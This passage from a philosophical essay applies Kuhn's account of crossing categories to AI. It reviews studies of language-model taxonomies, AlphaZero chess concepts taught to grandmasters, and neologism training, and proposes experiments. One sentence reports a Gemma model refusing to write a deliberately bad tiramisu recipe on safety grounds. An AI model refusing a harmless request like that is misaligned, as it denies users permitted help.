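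Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared word vectors from more than 40 models with human categories from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. For each model, they used a standard algorithm to divide the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored the agreement between clusters and categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The models' input vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best layer of each model reached about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models about a hundred times its size. In a 7-billion-parameter model whose training they could follow, agreement rose from almost 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

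A score of 0.55 indicates plenty of disagreement, but not whether any categories cross. Suppose people sort 40 things into fruit, vegetables, furniture and birds, ten of each. One model splits the fruit into two groups of five, merges the vegetables with the furniture and keeps the birds. Another keeps the furniture and the birds but forms two mixed groups, each with five fruits and five vegetables. Both models have four groups and share 1.5 of a possible 2 bits of information with people's categories. But the first model's groups fit into one tree with people's categories, while the second model's mixed groups each cross both fruit and vegetables. To find crossings, researchers would have to publish which items are in each cluster, not just the overall score.

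Agreement was much weaker on typicality, which is how good an example of its category an item is. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" also has a vector closer to that of "bird" than "penguin" does. The correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories matched people's typicality ratings less well than the input vectors did.

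On Kuhn's account, two speakers can share the structure of a lexicon while recognising its kinds by different clues, so disagreement about which birds are the best examples does not by itself show that their lexicons differ in structure. Such disagreement could still affect what they expect, because people generalise more readily from typical members. The test relies on distances between vectors, and a model might rank the birds differently if asked directly.

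Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. Part of this result follows from their method. They scored each set of categories partly by how far the items lie from the centre of their group in the model's own space. The clustering algorithm forms the model's categories by minimising that same distance, which gives them an advantage over people's categories.

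The study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because its method requires access to a model's vectors. Researchers have to rely on such models' answers to questions.

### If robins have it, do sparrows?

People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are far less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. It directly tests which categories are projectible, provided people know nothing about the property. Otherwise they may remember the answer.

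Studies of language models have mostly used real animals and objects. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, summarise three of them. Misra and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about properties and found that their inductions followed the taxonomy implicit in the data. Han and colleagues (2024) described the properties in the prompt and found broadly human-like patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that both the taxonomy and the similarity between a category and its members affected how models passed a property from one to the other.

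If a model treats "is a kind of" as strict inclusion, similarity should not affect its inferences from a category to its members. If all birds have some property, penguins have it as surely as robins do. A model that is more confident about robins uses its taxonomy loosely, as people often do.

Results on induction show which things a model groups together, but not whether it treats the groups as strictly exclusive, which is the first of the four conditions for a clash. Under strict exclusion, a model that classifies Rex as a dog should also classify him as not a cat. By contrast, assigning a higher probability of sesamoid bones to sparrows than to whales doesn't rule out that whales have them.

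With real animals, it is also hard to tell induction from memory, because nobody knows everything a model's training text contains about robins. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. They arranged eight made-up names in a tree that divides in two at each of three levels. The closest pairs in the tree shared six properties, the next closest four and the rest two. They stated these properties in sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly" and never mentioned the categories. They mixed the sentences into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, for 5,000 steps.

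One name in a pair had a property that the text never mentioned for its partner, and the six names outside the pair each had a different property. The models gave the partner a higher probability of having the first name's property than of having the others' properties. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, so the models had formed the categories from shared properties alone and used them to predict an unmentioned property. A clustering method also recovered the whole tree from the internal vectors of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The method always produces a tree that divides evenly in two, but it did not find the right tree before training.

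The effect was stronger in models already trained on more ordinary text. Among models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters given the same amount of new material, it was weaker in the larger ones. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise individual facts before they need to group those facts. If so, a model could repeat a foreign classification perfectly without using its kinds to make predictions, like Kuhn's speakers with "grue". The decline with size may not extend to the largest current models, since developers normally increase the data along with the size.

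### Two taxonomies in one model

Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on one taxonomy and then on another that regrouped the same eight names, separating names that had shared a category. If the two taxonomies pair a name with different partners, the two pairs cross.

During the second phase, the models gradually stopped generalising along the first taxonomy. They also generalised less strongly along the second than models that had never learned the first. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to interference from the earlier grouping.

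The forgetting is not evidence that the taxonomies clash, because in another experiment models lost a taxonomy within a few hundred steps after its sentences stopped appearing in the training text, even though no rival replaced it. The interference is more interesting, but the comparison lacks a control. Any earlier training on the same eight names might make new facts about them harder to learn. Sobotka and colleagues would need a third group of models that first learned a compatible taxonomy, for example one with the same broad groups but different subdivisions. The interference could be attributed to the crossing only if a crossing taxonomy interfered more than the compatible one.

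None of these experiments trained a language model on both taxonomies together from start to finish, so we do not know whether one can keep both. The linear network could keep both when its data supported both.

A prompt can introduce a second taxonomy without further training. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models, each with a billion parameters, to favour extending a property from one name to a second. They then gave the models prompts in which the first name shared properties with a third name instead. As the examples in the prompt accumulated, the models came to favour the third name.

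A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so each model should return to its original grouping when the prompt is gone. In this respect the models resemble Kuhn's bilinguals, but only to a limited extent, because they only shifted probabilities between two names. Nobody tested whether the models kept the two groupings separate when a prompt mixed them.

### An experiment on crossing kinds

None of these studies gives the same new facts to two systems with crossing categories and compares their predictions about the things that both categories contain. Sobotka and colleagues came close, since some of their models had learned only the first taxonomy by the end of the first phase, and they trained others on the second alone for comparison. They measured how well each group followed its own taxonomy but did not test both groups on the same item.

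A small change would make this a test of conflicting expectations. The two models' texts would use the same eight invented names, numbered 1 to 8. In model A's text, 1, 2, 3 and 4 share some properties, and 5, 6, 7 and 8 share others. In model B's text, 3, 4, 5 and 6 belong together, and so do 7, 8, 1 and 2. Both texts also state that nothing can belong to two groups. The first groups in A and B share 3 and 4, and each has two members that the other lacks, so they score the maximum of one third on the measure of crossing.

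Both models then receive the same two facts, that 1 is active only by day and that 6 is active only at night. If each model extends these facts to the other members of its groups, it should make the predictions in the table.

| Name | Prediction of model A | Prediction of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day | Day |
| 3 and 4 | Day | Night |
| 5 | Night | Night |
| 7 and 8 | Night | Day |

Neither model has learned anything false about the two animals, but nothing can be active both only by day and only at night. The predictions for 3 and 4 would therefore conflict as the astronomers' expectations about Mars did. Names 2 and 5 serve as a check, because if the models disagree about these too, something other than the crossing must be responsible.

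The experiment would need several copies of each model, trained with different names and random choices, to show how often two copies of A disagree. It would also need a model C, whose training text keeps A's two groups but divides each into pairs. Because a finer taxonomy does not conflict with a coarser one, C should make the same predictions as A, though perhaps with less confidence about 3 and 4.

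The size of the disagreement also matters. If A gives 3 a 55% probability of being active by day and B gives it 45%, they differ only in degree, as the two linear networks did. Kuhn's argument requires speakers to be committed to their expectations, so A's probability should be close to one and B's close to zero. Researchers should also ask each model directly whether something can belong to two of its groups, since the experiment assumes each model has learned that nothing can.

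Researchers could question existing models and people in a similar way, without any training. A tomato is a fruit for botanists and a vegetable for cooks. The botanists' fruits and the cooks' vegetables partly overlap, because both include tomatoes, but only the first includes apples and only the second includes carrots. A researcher could say that apples contain one invented enzyme and carrots another, that no plant contains both, and that tomatoes contain one of them, and then ask which one tomatoes contain. A person or model that relies on the botanists' category should choose the apples' enzyme, and one that relies on the cooks' category should choose the carrots'.

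A researcher would first have to find items that a model and a group of people consistently sort differently across more than one task. The prompts would also need careful wording, since mentioning salads or seeds could suggest a culinary or botanical taxonomy. If the model's answers changed with the wording as often as they differed from people's, the researcher would have no reason to think that the model divides things into different kinds than people do.

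## Teaching one system's categories to another

Kuhn predicted that someone can learn a kind from a foreign lexicon but can't translate it into their old vocabulary, and so has to keep the two vocabularies apart. To test this, researchers would have to track what happens to a learner's old kinds when the learner acquires a new one. The closest experiments have taught a machine's chess ideas to grandmasters and new words to language models. Most of these lessons worked, which agrees with Kuhn's prediction that foreign kinds can be learned. But we would expect the same result if the learners had simply lacked a category and then acquired it.

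### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

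They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero judged best with inferior lines from its search. Let **z**⁺ₜ be the network's representation of the position after *t* moves of the best line, and **z**⁻ₜ its representation at the same point of an inferior line. A candidate concept is a vector **v** for which

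**v** · **z**⁺ₜ > **v** · **z**⁻ₜ

at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.) Of the vectors that satisfy this, their method picks one with few entries other than zero.

Two filters then removed more than 98% of the candidates. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second checked whether representations of positions from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept's vector better than representations of positions from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder.

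The second filter limits what we can learn about Kuhn from the study, because it selects ideas that are missing from human games. It also compares games rather than how players think. AlphaZero's network encoded the positions from both sets of games, so the comparison can't show how a grandmaster would group them.

In the trial, each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The puzzles weren't labeled by concept, so the players had to learn from examples, as Kuhn's child did with swans, but without hearing any names.

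| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero.

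A more serious problem is that the trial with grandmasters had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think top players are less susceptible to it. They describe the trial as a proof of concept.

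Some of AlphaZero's ideas go against human principles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the Black king, so a few moves later it was worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, while a knight and a bishop together are worth six. The player who trained on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

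AlphaZero's plan and the human principle lead to different moves in the same position, which resembles the conflict of expectations in Kuhn's account, but they don't contradict each other, because every grandmaster knows that the rule against giving up a queen has exceptions. The grandmasters could also explain some of the moves in ordinary chess terms. One said that a queen move stopped an enemy knight from advancing and protected an important square. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position and how it combines them. If so, the grandmasters learned new uses for kinds they already had.

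The trial measured only whether players agreed with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show what happened to their older ideas. A further round could use positions where the lesson and the older principle lead to different moves. Researchers would ask each player what AlphaZero would do and what a strong human would do. A player who had become bilingual in Kuhn's sense should get both right. If the lesson had disturbed the old ideas instead, players should do worse than before on positions where ordinary principles give the best move.

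### New words for language models

Schut and colleagues remark that a truly new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, turn this idea into a research programme. They assume that people and machines form different concepts, and argue that familiar words hide the difference. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was favourable, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's category its own name, to remind us that it may not match our notion of sentiment.

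They also describe a way to teach a model a new word. A language model has a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a vector for the invented word, often starting with a copy of an unrelated existing word's vector. They then write prompts that contain the new word and pair each with two answers, one that has the intended quality and one that lacks it. Training changes only the new vector, making the first answer more likely and the second less likely. A prompt that doesn't contain the new word never uses its vector, so the model responds exactly as before.

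In one demonstration, researchers asked a small Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 attempts it had found the right number only about 20% of the time. A new word trained to produce varied answers made its guesses much more diverse. In another demonstration, the researchers used a new word to teach humans one of the model's categories. Gemma scored its own answers, and they trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 on average, against 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, the model refused on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the new word had helped to show which answers the model rates as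 bad.

In a larger study later that year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven qualities of an answer, including brevity, flattery and being wrong, using 2,100 examples for each word. On average, the words moved a newer Gemma model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. Only the word for long answers did badly, at 36%.

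They then asked the model what the new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. They checked the descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the new words. On average, the model's longer descriptions moved its behaviour 83% of the distance, while the best one-word synonyms moved it 39%.

This check bears on Kuhn's claim that a foreign kind cannot be translated. The old vocabulary could apparently express most of what the new words did. But a description may make answers as short or flattering as the new word does without meaning the same thing. The test was also easy to pass because each quality already had an English description. A stronger model had written the training answers by following plain English instructions, such as a request for a short answer.

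Gemma gave a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for "a lack answer", without using the new word, its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models therefore already responded to "lack" in a way that people don't. But people have no rival category here, since most would be puzzled by a request for a lack answer.

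### Gaps and conflicts

Schut et al. and Hewitt et al. both picture the problem as two overlapping circles, one containing all human knowledge and the other all machine knowledge. The aim is to teach people something that lies only in the machine circle. Each concept is a point, so the picture can't show whether two concepts share some of their members.

A Ptolemaic astronomer who has just read Galileo has no term for "moon of Jupiter" or for the Copernican "planet", so the picture puts both in the same region. He can fill the first gap by adding "moon of Jupiter" as a name for four newly discovered bodies. Their motion around Jupiter may count against his theory, but the new kind doesn't partly overlap any of his old ones. The Copernican "planet", however, partly overlaps his own. Kuhn's thesis needs cases like this second one, in which a new word conflicts with the words already there.

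Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim come closer to Kuhn when they predict that even concepts that people and machines seem to share will differ. They describe the model's concept of sentiment as partly overlapping with the human one. If some texts are favourable only by the model's concept and others only by the human one, the two categories overlap without either containing the other. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim only predict this difference, and don't count the texts on which the model and people disagree.

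Their training method also couldn't reveal much disturbance to the old words, because it is designed to protect them. The model's weights are frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Kuhn's bilinguals have to make an effort to keep two vocabularies apart, whereas freezing the weights keeps them apart in the model. The model is also only half bilingual, because it can read the new word but can't produce it.

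A conflict could still appear in prompts that combine new words with each other or with old ones. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried combinations, such as a request for an answer that was both flattering and one sentence long, and these worked quite well. Kuhn's principle gives no reason to expect a conflict here, because length and flattery are separate matters and neither is a kind of thing. A harder test would be to teach the model a word for a kind that partly overlaps one of its own, use both words in one prompt, and check whether its predictions about the shared members contradict each other.

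### Adding classes to a trained network

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, since an engineer can add a class and measure the effect on the old ones. The result depends on how much of the network she retrains. If she freezes the representations and trains only a new output, the scores of the old classes can't change. A representation with many dimensions has room for almost any extra class, so this method would hide a conflict, as the frozen language model does.

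Engineers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) notes that this gives excellent results even with little data, and infers that networks learn features useful for more than one task. These results also suggest that new classes are usually easy to add. But an engineer who needs only the new classes has no reason to check whether the network still has the old ones.

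If she retrains the whole network on the new class alone, the old classes may suffer for a reason that has nothing to do with Kuhn. Suppose a very small model computes a score for "duck" from two features:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A mallard has the features (1, 0) and should score 1. The model learns this with the weights (1, 0). The engineer then shows it only coots, which have the features (1, 1) and should score 0. Training lowers both weights equally until the coot's score is 0, which leaves the weights at (½, −½). The mallard's score has fallen to ½, although the new training included no mallards. The weights (1, −1) would give both birds the correct score, and the model learns them if it trains on both together.

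Suppose a second teacher uses "duck" for a kind that excludes mallards. The first teacher's lesson requires a score of 1 for the mallard, and the second's requires 0. If the model trains on both lessons together, its score for the mallard settles at ½, and no weights would give a lower total error.

The mallard's final score is the same in both cases, so a drop in performance on old classes doesn't show what caused it. In the first case, training on the old examples again restores the score to 1. In the second case, it can't, because the two lessons conflict unless the model is told which teacher's vocabulary to use.

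Telling the model which vocabulary applies may not be enough either. Suppose the model calls a body a planet if its score is above zero, and a signal for the Copernican vocabulary adds a constant *b* to every score. Then *b* would have to be negative to exclude the Sun and positive to include the Earth. Such a signal can widen or narrow a category, but it can't produce one that crosses the original, losing some members and gaining others. The model needs either separate outputs for crossing kinds or a layer that combines the signal with each body's features. Learning a crossing kind therefore takes more capacity than learning a finer or broader one, though a large network has more than enough.

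Schut and colleagues checked what else changed when they taught their student network a chess concept. The student agreed with AlphaZero more often on new positions that illustrated the concept, and also on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it played those positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. Learning the concept apparently did not harm its play elsewhere. But the student was an earlier version of its teacher and would probably have learned similar concepts anyway, so the new concept was unlikely to clash with its existing ones.

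Sobotka and colleagues found interference when they retrained language models on a regrouped set of names. This is a better candidate for a conflict, but they did not compare it with the effect of a compatible taxonomy. The chess study and the work on new words also lack such a comparison. A study of image classifiers could include it by teaching some copies a class that subdivides an old one and others a class that partly overlaps an old one, while regularly retraining all the copies on the old classes.

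### Do networks learn human concepts at all?

Kuhn's account would matter less for networks if they had no concepts comparable to ours. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) criticises the assumption that a network must learn human concepts to do human tasks. People share concepts partly because they need to talk to one another, which training does not require of a network. A network with a single simple task can also find shortcuts. Freiesleben mentions a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. These arguments have less force for language models, which learn from text that people wrote in order to communicate.

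According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or altering it changes the predictions that depend on the concept. He finds little evidence that single units meet this standard for human concepts. One well-known study compared the regions of pictures where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled. Even the best examples overlapped by only 30% on the Jaccard index, and any overlap above 4% counted as a match. In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

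A network can also spread a concept over many units. Freiesleben describes experiments in which researchers find a direction in the representation for a concept such as "red" and then shift the representations of pictures along it. This changes how a classifier responds to fire engines, so the classifier uses the colour. But adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon, which suggests that it also relies on features people don't use. Some of these features are reliable in ordinary pictures. For instance, a network can recognise sweaters by their typical texture. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

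Faint noise also makes crossing categories easy to find. People and the classifier both call an ordinary gibbon a gibbon, but only the classifier gives that label to the altered panda. If similar noise makes the classifier call a real gibbon something else, its "gibbon" category crosses people's. The same method would presumably work for most labels, so crossing by itself means even less here than in biology.

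The opposing view is that capable networks will come to share many of our concepts because they learn about the same world. Some of the best evidence comes from chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that simple probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. The concepts became readable at around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. Since nobody had taught AlphaZero these concepts, they must be useful for playing well, or at least correlated with something that is.

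However, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that a different network, which plays at grandmaster level, encodes human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may instead just be discarding descriptions of the board that they no longer need to choose a move. In that case, they lack the human concepts but need not have rival ones.

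Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that larger models will close the gap. They grant that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but think it will probably widen as machines come to do things that people can't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they conjecture that people can understand whatever a network has learned that lets it deal with new cases. They argue that research into the inner workings of networks can't succeed unless this is true, but that isn't evidence for the conjecture.

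Even if they are right, people and networks need not share the same kinds. A historian can understand Ptolemy's "planet" without using it to predict anything, and a researcher might understand a network's category in the same way. Evidence that networks share many human concepts is also compatible with Kuhn's thesis, because he expected lexicons to overlap in major ways and his thesis concerns the few kinds that cut across each other.
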